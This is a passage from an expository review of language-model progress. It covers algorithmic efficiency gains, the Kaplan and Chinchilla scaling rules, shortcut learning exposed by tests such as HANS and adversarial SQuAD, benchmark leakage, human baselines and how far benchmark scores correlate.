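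| Component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the vectors before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

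No single change doubled training efficiency, and the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Researchers built a "retro" transformer with four components set back to roughly their 2017 form. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. In that comparison the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM.

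Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Swapping one old part into a new design therefore exaggerates how much that part has improved. The size of the shortfall is less certain than its direction. When the team compared individual training runs rather than curves fitted through many runs, the gain from the four components was 2.7 instead of 1.33. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, the combined gain from three changes was 3.48, close to the 3.65 product of their separate gains.

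Even including generous figures from other papers for better data, better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of their parameters for each token, the total gain at this small scale is about 76-fold. The estimate of 22,000-fold is roughly 290 times larger.

### An advantage that grows with compute

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They assumed that a loss of 1.9 is unavoidable and fitted a power law to the loss above that. This excess falls as C^−0.093 for the modern transformer, C^−0.089 for the retro one and C^−0.067 for the LSTM.

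Small differences between these exponents matter over large ranges of compute. To cut the excess loss from 3.4 to 2.5, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute and the transformer about 27 times as much. The transformer's advantage should therefore grow by a factor of about 3.6, and in the team's comparison it grows from 7.9 at the higher loss to 29 at the lower one. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the inventions since 2017 improve efficiency by a roughly constant factor.

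Extended to the compute budgets typical of 2017, the curves give the transformer about a 77-fold advantage, somewhat above Sanderson and colleagues' range and far above Ho and colleagues' estimate of 9.6. Part of the gap with Ho and colleagues is expected, because their formula gives the transformer a nearly fixed gain. Any advantage that grew with compute budgets would have been counted in the yearly trend, as if it came from a series of new inventions.

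### The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules

The other growing gain comes from how a team divides a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, rather than from network design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule under which, for compute C, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27, so most extra compute goes into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at nearly the same rate. Their finding is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to the small size of the test models, a parameter count that left out the embedding table, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

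The formulas that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed show how far apart the rules are. With 10²² operations:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 41 billion | 40 billion | 0.54 |
| Chinchilla rule | 5 billion | 320 billion | 0.45 |

A team following the Chinchilla rule could reach 0.54 with about 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, so f is about 3.4. At 10²⁰ operations, f is only 1.2. Beyond roughly 10²³, f grows about as fast as the square root of compute. The calculation assumes that Hoffmann's loss formula is correct and that developers followed one rule and then the other, although many of their recipes are unknown.

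### Dividing up a gain of 3,360

Gundlach and colleagues then combined the individual gains at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the compute level they take as typical of notable models in 2023. Because these gains multiply, comparing their shares means taking logarithms, which add.

| Source | Factor | log₁₀ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
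| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two changes thus supply 88 percent of the total. The last row is mostly a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, a figure the team took from other papers. Much of the 352-fold gain was not available when the transformer appeared, but came later as budgets grew, without requiring new inventions. With a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, all the listed inventions together give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would give.

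The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. The yearly rates differ more than the totals suggest, because Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold gain covers the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year, while a 22,000-fold gain over nine years is about 3 times a year.

### Weak points in the extrapolation

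The LSTM runs used at most about 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure for 2023 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction. The total ranges from 485 to 35,860 when the curves are pinned to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, and from 17 to 2.16 million when they are not. The two large changes account for most of the log gain either way, so the claim that the gains are concentrated is much more robust than the estimate of 3,360. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a total of 6,930 for the same years, apparently from another version of the work. That total is about twice as large as 3,360, but scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of 2,700, or 89 percent of the log gain.

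The baseline is a single LSTM design with one layer. The team checked that two layers did worse and that removing dropout helped, and they tuned the learning rate at many sizes. Still, researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost no time learning how to scale LSTMs. RoBERTa's team had shown with BERT how much an undertrained baseline can exaggerate a successor's gains, and a better LSTM recipe would shrink the 352 figure. The short training sequences of 128 tokens may instead make the figure too low, since transformers probably gain more from long contexts.

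Mixture-of-experts networks may belong with the scale-dependent changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies in which their gain rose with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. If they do belong there, progress would depend even more on scale, but it would be spread over three changes instead of two.

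Loss on text also leaves out much of what benchmark scores measure, including the effect of training on better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gain on ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks instead. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each stage from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The modest 3.7 is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' results, since the comparison starts with GPT-2 and so leaves out the move from LSTMs. Changing both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is again well short of the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

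A few innovations account for most of the gain if progress is measured by loss and the period includes 2017. For benchmark scores after 2019, the largest known contribution came from gradually improving the training text, at least in small models. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from lower-quality text as well.

### Other estimates from 2025 and 2026

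Estimates for recent models are often much higher, mainly because they cover more than pretraining. They include post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length, and often distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of its training compute, but the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT.

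The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated catch-up progress at 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drive the result. Many people believe that the developers of both models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make any later model look efficient by comparison.

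| Estimate | What it covers | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | published models, 2012–2023, loss on text | about 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023, loss on text | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | small models, 2019–2025, benchmark scores | 1.57× |
| Epoch AI | best guess for all training, including post-training | about 10× (2× to 50×) |
| MIRI | models of 2023–2025, including post-training | 16× to 60× |

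Ho finds his own estimate of a tenfold efficiency gain per year hard to explain by algorithms alone. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between two networks that look rather similar. He attributes the speed to better data and to gains that depend on scale, but considers the evidence for both incomplete.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates gains that all developers share from those specific to one company. The shared gain was 7.5-fold over a period in which compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, a kind of variation that Whitfill said the earlier formula left out.

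### What a slowdown in compute would do

Forecasters often treat compute and algorithms as separate trends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, lists training compute for the largest models as growing about 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency as growing 2 to 6 times a year. If efficiency gains depend on compute, a forecaster cannot assume that compute growth will slow while efficiency growth stays the same.

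If compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a series of mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM. If budgets only doubled each year, the same curves would give about 27 percent, and with flat budgets the efficiency advantage would stop growing. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same series is more efficient by a constant factor of 2. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless forecasters also state the baseline and the growth in compute they assume.

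Forethought made a similar calculation with an earlier version of the figures. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it actually did, but only about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute came from the one-time switch to transformers, so progress would be slower still without a comparable new invention. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stops growing in that model, capability eventually stops growing too, however good the algorithms become.

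Less compute could also make new inventions harder to find. A team limited to Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model would have dropped sparse attention as a failure. Forethought adds that very large compute budgets might reveal inventions that nobody can recognise today, so past rates may be a poor guide to future ones, which could be higher or lower.

Better data may not depend on compute in the same way. Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks data explains this better than scale-dependent algorithms do. If he is right, a halt in compute growth would slow progress less than the LSTM comparison suggests. Nobody has yet run the data experiments at a large enough scale to tell.

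## Tests of whether higher scores reflect language understanding

Matched comparisons and efficiency estimates can show what raised a score, but not whether the score reflects language understanding. A model can score higher by using a shortcut, a surface pattern in a dataset that leads to the right answer without the intended skill. If pretraining makes a network better at learning from examples, it probably also makes the network better at learning shortcuts. Shortcuts could explain higher scores even on many benchmarks at once, because each dataset can have its own and a model that learns well may find them all.

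### Cue words in an argument task

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, investigated a suspiciously high BERT score. The task supplies a claim and a reason, and the system must choose which of two statements makes the reason support the claim. In one item the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Guessing scores 50 percent, and in a 2018 competition only one entry got above 60. The best of twenty BERT-large runs, trained on only 1,210 examples, reached 77 percent, three points below the average for people with no training in the task. The median was 71 percent, and in five runs the model failed to learn anything.

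A system could guess some of the answers from the wording of the statements. In 64 percent of the items, the word "not" appears in only one of the two statements, and that statement is the right one 61 percent of the time. Words such as "is", "do" and "are" are weaker cues. "Not" cannot explain BERT's score by itself, because in the test set the statement containing it is right only 52 percent of the time. A system that chose that statement and guessed on the remaining items would score about 52 percent. BERT must have combined many cues, and Niven and Kao found that it had learned when to ignore "not" better than simpler networks had.

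Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason. This leaves no argument to judge, yet the best run scored 71 percent. Adding only the reason raised the best score to 75, and adding only the claim raised it to 73. They added the gains of four and two points to 71 and concluded that cues explain all of BERT's best score of 77. The sum is only a rough estimate because it combines the best runs of separate experiments, and adding either the reason or the claim lowered the median score.

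Their balanced test is much stronger evidence. For each item they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other statement the right one. Every statement is now right once and wrong once, so no pattern in the statements can help. BERT, trained on the original items, scored 53 percent on the balanced test in its best run and 50 percent on average. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, had added mirrored items of this kind to its training data. Its networks then did no better than guessing, which the researchers took as a sign that words and phrases alone could not solve the task. Mirroring the test set as well would have exposed the cues.

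The 77 percent score therefore does not measure skill at following arguments. BERT might still be able to learn that skill from other data, since these 1,210 examples could be answered in an easier way. Most benchmarks can't be repaired like this one, because the repair requires every item to have an opposite with a known answer.

### Three word-overlap shortcuts

A second method is to guess which shortcut a model uses and write items on which that shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for MNLI, GLUE's largest entailment task, which asks whether a premise implies a hypothesis. They suspected that models were judging by the words the premise and hypothesis share. The table lists three versions of this shortcut, each a special case of the one above it, with the numbers of MNLI training examples that support and contradict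 it.

| Shortcut | Assumption | Example where it fails | Supporting / contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | A premise implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
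| Constituent | A premise implies any complete clause or phrase within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

A model learns little even from the contradicting examples, because 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, which the model can use as another shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues used 30 templates to generate HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Every verb in HANS appears at least 50 times in MNLI in the constructions that HANS uses, so unfamiliar verbs do not explain a model's errors.

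"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (2019) tested BERT-base and three older systems on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shortcuts such as word overlap give the right answer only half the time. BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI, where it scored 84 percent, and the older systems were trained on the same data. All four were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts work, but they mostly scored below 10 percent on the others, where chance is 50. BERT did better than the rest on lexical overlap, but it got 0 percent on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Linguists new to HANS scored 97 percent. Crowdworkers scored only 76, but they did equally well on both halves, so difficulty cannot explain why the models' errors were concentrated in one half.

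McCoy and colleagues repaired this failure by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the 393,000 in MNLI's training set. BERT then did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score only rose from 84.1 to 84.4. Two versions of BERT can therefore have almost the same benchmark score even though only one relies on the shortcuts.

When the researchers left some templates out of the extra training data, the improvement carried over to only some of them. BERT scored 0 percent on passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis, probably because most of the passives remaining in its training data did not. BERT had very likely learned the grammar it needed in pretraining, because other researchers had found that it handled subject-verb agreement well, but MNLI's examples rarely required that grammar. HANS therefore measures what a model learned from a particular training set, which is narrower than what the model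 could learn.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI. Of the 9,815 items, there were 6,526 that every copy got right and 526 that every copy got wrong, though some of those 526 arguably have the wrong label.

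On HANS, the copies' accuracy ranged from 5 to 55 percent when the hypothesis reused the premise's words in a different order and did not follow from it, and from 0 to 66 percent on subject-object swaps. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) divides the copies into two groups, one that made some use of grammar and one that treated a sentence more or less as an unordered collection of words. MNLI scores cannot separate the two groups, so a team that picks its best copy by MNLI score could get one from either group by chance.

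The spread also weakens conclusions from HANS itself. The 0 percent on swaps in the first HANS study lies at the very bottom of the range that the 100 copies covered. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explained why such tests are unstable. If cᵢ is 1 when a model gets item i right and 0 otherwise, the variance of its accuracy over N items is

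Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [ Σ Var(cᵢ) + Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ) ]

where the second sum covers all pairs of different items. MNLI's items have little in common, so the second sum is small. Items from one HANS template tend to flip from right to wrong together, which makes the second sum large. Across ten runs, BERT-base's score varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on HANS and 0.24 on MNLI, although HANS has three times as many items. Its 30,000 pairs amount to far fewer independent observations.

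### Scores on data unlike the training set

Zhou and colleagues also ran the ten-run test on larger and newer models, training them all on MNLI and SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. The table gives average accuracy. ESIM is a recurrent network from 2017. The numbers, antonyms and negation columns come from a "stress test" of altered MNLI items, and SICK contains sentence pairs based on photo and video captions.

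| Model | MNLI | HANS | Numbers | Antonyms | Negation | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 77.4 | 49.9 | 21.0 | 53.2 | 51.6 | 55.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.7 | 62.3 | 39.0 | 65.0 | 55.4 | 57.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.6 | 72.4 | 49.6 | 72.3 | 62.3 | 57.2 |
| XLNet-large | 89.5 | 75.8 | 62.1 | 84.3 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 79.0 | 60.0 | 57.8 |

From BERT-base to RoBERTa-large, the error rate fell by about 35 percent on MNLI, 36 on HANS and 37 on the numbers test. If the newer models had only become better at exploiting MNLI's shortcuts, their HANS scores should have stayed flat or fallen. But errors fell by only 10 percent on negation, and SICK scores barely moved.

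The HANS scores are also less impressive than they look, because a model that always answers "yes" scores 50. If RoBERTa-large was still nearly perfect on the half where the shortcuts work, its score of 75.9 means it got about 52 percent on the other half. By the same arithmetic, BERT-base got about 25 percent there, so the models had improved from well below chance to roughly chance on that half.

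Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the source of the improvement. BERT-base scored 62.5 on HANS with pretraining and 49.9 when it started from random weights. They suspected that pretrained models learn more from the few MNLI examples that contradict the shortcut, so they removed such examples from the training data, starting with the pairs that shared the most words. With 6.4 percent removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, while removing the same number of random examples did no harm. Pretraining had helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but not handle a pattern that the training data lacked.

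Fine-tuning for longer also helped. BERT's MNLI score levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its HANS score kept rising until about the tenth. Some of the early failures on HANS therefore occurred because fine-tuning was stopped too soon, as BERT's original pretraining had been.

One GLUE task showed no such improvement. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on QQP, the Quora question pairs, and tested them on pairs that use the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" Pretraining raised BERT-base's QQP score from 83 to 91 percent but lowered its score on the reordered pairs from 41 to 36 percent. RoBERTa-large scored 40 percent on those pairs. The models would probably have needed many more counterexamples, since QQP contains only 247 and the sentences are longer and more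 complex than those in HANS.

HANS and the reordered questions are deliberately awkward, but *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used ordinary text from a different source than the training data, across seven datasets. When the source changed, an older recurrent model lost more than 35 percent of its performance on sentence similarity, while RoBERTa improved slightly. A BERT-base model trained on the telephone conversations in MNLI scored 81.4 percent on other telephone conversations, 82.3 on letters and 80.8 on face-to-face conversations.

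Larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones. RoBERTa held up better than BERT-large, which Hendrycks and colleagues credited to its larger and more varied pretraining text. In RoBERTa's own step-by-step tests, this text was the one ingredient whose effect on SQuAD and MNLI looked small, so standard benchmarks may understate what varied text contributes.

### Adversarial SQuAD and outdated failures

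One of the best-known demonstrations of failure predates BERT. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. They made the sentences in four steps:

1. A program changes the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
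2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

In the harsher version, AddSent, the program tries up to five such sentences on a model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. In the milder version, AddOneSent, it adds one at random. AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen published systems from 75 to 36. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because AddSent uses the worst of several attempts, so any human slip counts. People scored 89.2 on AddOneSent.

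Many later papers cited this result as evidence of a weakness in neural networks in general. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objected that the systems tested were out of date, and compared their scores with those Zhou and colleagues had measured for newer models.

| F1 on | ReasoNet ensemble, 2017 | BERT-base, 2018 | XLNet-base, 2019 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD 1.1 questions | 81 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
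| AddSent | 39 | 64 | 69 | 80 |
| AddOneSent | 50 | 72 | 77 | 89 |

In two years, the error rate roughly halved, from 61 to 31 percent on AddSent and from 50 to 23 percent on AddOneSent. The error rate on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by a slightly smaller proportion, from 19 to 11 percent. XLNet-base, the smaller version of XLNet, was still 12 points behind people on AddOneSent, compared with about 4 on the original questions. The remaining weakness was real, but much smaller than a reader would infer from the citations.

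Bowman thinks the problem is common because studying a model's weaknesses takes longer than announcing its strengths. He sampled ten papers analysing pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. Readers of such papers compare the successes of the newest systems with the failures of older ones, which can be much weaker. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles when it had few training examples, while DeBERTa scored 96 percent.

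Bowman also warned about tests built from items a given model gets wrong. Any model that makes errors will score zero on a set of its own errors, and a similar model will do badly too, however capable either is in general. Absolute scores on such tests therefore don't measure ability. AddSent has this problem to a small degree because it selects sentences by their effect on the model. AddOneSent avoids it, so it is the better basis for comparing models over time.

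He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was well behind the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. By that standard, the first HANS study needs a caveat because it used BERT-base when BERT-large was already available, and RoBERTa came out five months later. The general finding is less affected, since even the larger models scored only about chance on the hard half.

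Besides inaccurate citations, Bowman worries that people who run a language system and see it working will stop listening to researchers who say it does not understand language, including when those researchers warn of harmful biases. He also worries that understating what systems can do leaves governments and the public less prepared for better ones.

### Freshly written questions and leaked ones

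Years of competition on the same test set can inflate scores in another way, because teams keep the ideas that happen to work on it. A direct check is to write new questions the same way. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated the process used to create SQuAD 1.1, with the same instructions, interface and pay (adjusted for inflation). They built four new test sets, one each from Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They then ran more than 100 models exactly as teams had submitted them to the leaderboard.

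| System | Original SQuAD (F1) | New Wikipedia questions | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (before BERT) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| Humans (the researchers) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, the models lost an average of 1.5 points, and their ranking hardly changed. The newest models did not lose far more than the old ones, as they should have if teams had been tuning to the old test set. Losses were larger on the other sources, averaging 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. But models that did better on SQuAD also did better on these sources. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.2 extra points on Reddit and 1.4 on Amazon. BERT-large beat BiDAF by 15.5 points on SQuAD and by 24.6 points on Amazon reviews.

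The gains on SQuAD persisted on new Wikipedia questions, which is the most reassuring evidence of the period about the rise across many benchmarks. A gain that came from repeated use of one test set would have vanished on new questions. But the new questions cannot detect a shortcut built into the way SQuAD's questions are produced, because the same procedure would reproduce it. Detecting that kind of shortcut takes tests such as HANS and AddOneSent.

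New questions also help check whether leaked test data raised scores. If test items and their answers are in a model's pretraining text, the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, as did most of BERT's pretraining text, so that text probably included many of the paragraphs, though not the questions. If this had given BERT a large advantage, BERT should have lost more than BiDAF on text from outside Wikipedia. On Amazon reviews, BERT lost 11.9 points and BiDAF lost 21.0. Miller and colleagues wrote the new questions after teams had submitted the models, so no model can have trained on them. The small loss on the new Wikipedia set suggests that leaked questions also contributed little to SQuAD scores up to early 2020.

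Comparing scores on public and secret items can also reveal a leak. Three entries in Miller and colleagues' collection scored much higher on SQuAD's public development set than their secret test scores predicted, and all three turned out to have trained on the development set. Overlap between a task's training and test questions also inflates scores. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, cite a study of a model that answered questions from memory. On the WebQuestions dataset, the model got 76 percent right on items that overlapped with its training data, but below 2 percent on items whose question and answer were both new to it.

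Leaks are a greater danger for later models, because one large collection of web pages can include the items of many public benchmarks. Training on it could raise many scores at once without any gain in ability, which would look like the broad progress of 2018 and 2019. Diagnostic sets such as HANS and the new SQuAD questions have also been online for years, so a recent model's high score on them may reflect memory. To test a current model, researchers need items written after its pretraining text was collected, and they need them for several benchmarks if scores rose on several.

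### What a human baseline measures

Scores above a human estimate seem to settle the question of understanding, but that depends on how good the estimate is. Tedeschi and colleagues examined the human scores for SuperGLUE and SQuAD and found several flaws:

- On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only a sample of the test items, while systems answered all of them. For the yes/no questions (BoolQ) the sample was 100 items, about 3 percent of the test set.
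- The human score is a majority vote on most tasks but an average of individual scores on the word-sense task, which gives people no chance to correct one another.
- Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour for filling in missing names to $23.75 for tasks that SuperGLUE's own team ran. Nobody published the pay for MultiRC, the task that supplied most of Vega v2's lead over the human estimate.
- Some labels are wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is "true".

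Wrong labels lower human scores more than model scores, since a model can learn a dataset's labeling patterns from its training examples. The human score of 89.0 on BoolQ is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 3 points, because it comes from 100 items. The best system in Tedeschi and colleagues' comparison scored 3.4 points higher, a lead that could be due to chance in the choice of items.

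Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman performance, but that nobody could rule it out either, because nobody had compared people and systems on equal terms. Miller and colleagues had come fairly close to such a comparison for SQuAD. They answered about 1,000 questions on each test set themselves, after practising on 500 with feedback. They scored 95.1 on the original questions, level with XLNet, whereas the crowdworkers of 2016 had scored 86.8, well behind it. Their scores fell by 2.9 points on Reddit posts and 3.0 on Amazon reviews, a fraction of what the models lost.

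## How far benchmark scores move together, and forecasts made from them

BERT's eleven records of October 2018 all came from one pretrained network. The more closely scores on different tasks move together, the fewer independent confirmations of progress those records provide. A short formula calculates that number from the correlation between scores, which can be estimated from recent score tables that cover many more models than those of 2019.

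### The effective number of independent tasks

Suppose a new model's gain on each of n tasks has variance σ², and the gains on any two tasks have correlation r. If r is 1, the gains always rise and fall together, and if r is 0, they are unrelated. The sum of the gains contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of size rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average gain:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

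An average over m independent tasks would have variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

and this m is the effective number of independent tasks. For GLUE's nine tasks and a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustration, m is 9/7.4, or about 1.2. Adding tasks barely helps. Ten tasks also give about 1.2, and no number of tasks can push m above 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

Correlation between tasks matters when all the scores rise at once. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one, so each score is equally likely to rise or fall by luck. If the nine tasks were independent, all nine scores would rise only once in 512 tries. If the gains were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 between tasks, this would happen about once in four tries.

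A benchmark with a low effective number of tasks can still be useful. The variance of the average gain is the sum of a shared part, rσ², and a task-specific part, (1 − r)σ²/n. With nine tasks and r = 0.8, the shared part is 97 percent of the total, so the average precisely measures whatever the tasks have in common. But the scores don't show what that is. It could be skill with language or a pretraining text that happens to suit all nine tasks.

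### How much one dimension explains

Epoch AI calculated correlations between the benchmarks in its public collection by comparing how each pair ranks the models scored on both. The median correlation was 0.73 across 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI gives both numbers). With either count, the effective number of independent benchmarks is about 1.3. Whether two benchmarks covered the same subject made little difference. Epoch AI's summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, but its notes on method reverse the two figures.

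These correlations depend on which models are in the table. METR's time horizons benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Another benchmark includes only models released since December 2024, which are closer in ability, so their order can more easily change from one benchmark to another. The same was true in 2019. RoBERTa scored higher than BERT on every GLUE task, but when Yang and colleagues retrained XLNet with RoBERTa's settings, it scored higher than RoBERTa on some tasks and lower on others.

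Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The analysis includes only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and it fills in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models.

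The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive and fairly even. Among the twelve benchmarks that carried most of the weight, they ranged from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. If all benchmarks were equally correlated, the first component's share of the variance would be 1/m, so a share of one half corresponds to about two independent benchmarks. That is more than the 1.3 from the rank correlations, but the two calculations used different sets of benchmarks. Filling in missing scores probably also made the benchmarks look more alike than they are, because each model's missing scores came from models with similar results on the other benchmarks.

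To check which components were real, the researchers compared them with components from random data of the same shape. Only the first stood out clearly. The second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. The second component had positive weights for tests of computer use and other multi-step tasks, and negative weights for video understanding and the hardest mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models.

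*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) also found that a few dimensions are enough to describe the scores of about 100 public models. In this account, families of models differ only in how efficiently they convert training compute into capability, and capability then determines the scores. The scores of models such as GPT-4 on multi-step agent tasks were predictable from simpler benchmarks that include no such tasks. This is a harder test of the common dimensions than a high correlation, because agent tasks were not used to define them.

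A shared dimension can also make a benchmark's name misleading. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines AI safety benchmarks across dozens of models and reports that many of them correlate highly with general capability and training compute. A developer could therefore present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. Similarly, a record on a benchmark named after a particular skill, such as reading comprehension, is evidence of progress in that skill only to the extent that the score exceeds what the model's general level would predict.

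### General ability or shared training

Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce nearly the same table of scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves all of them. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers do all of that work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

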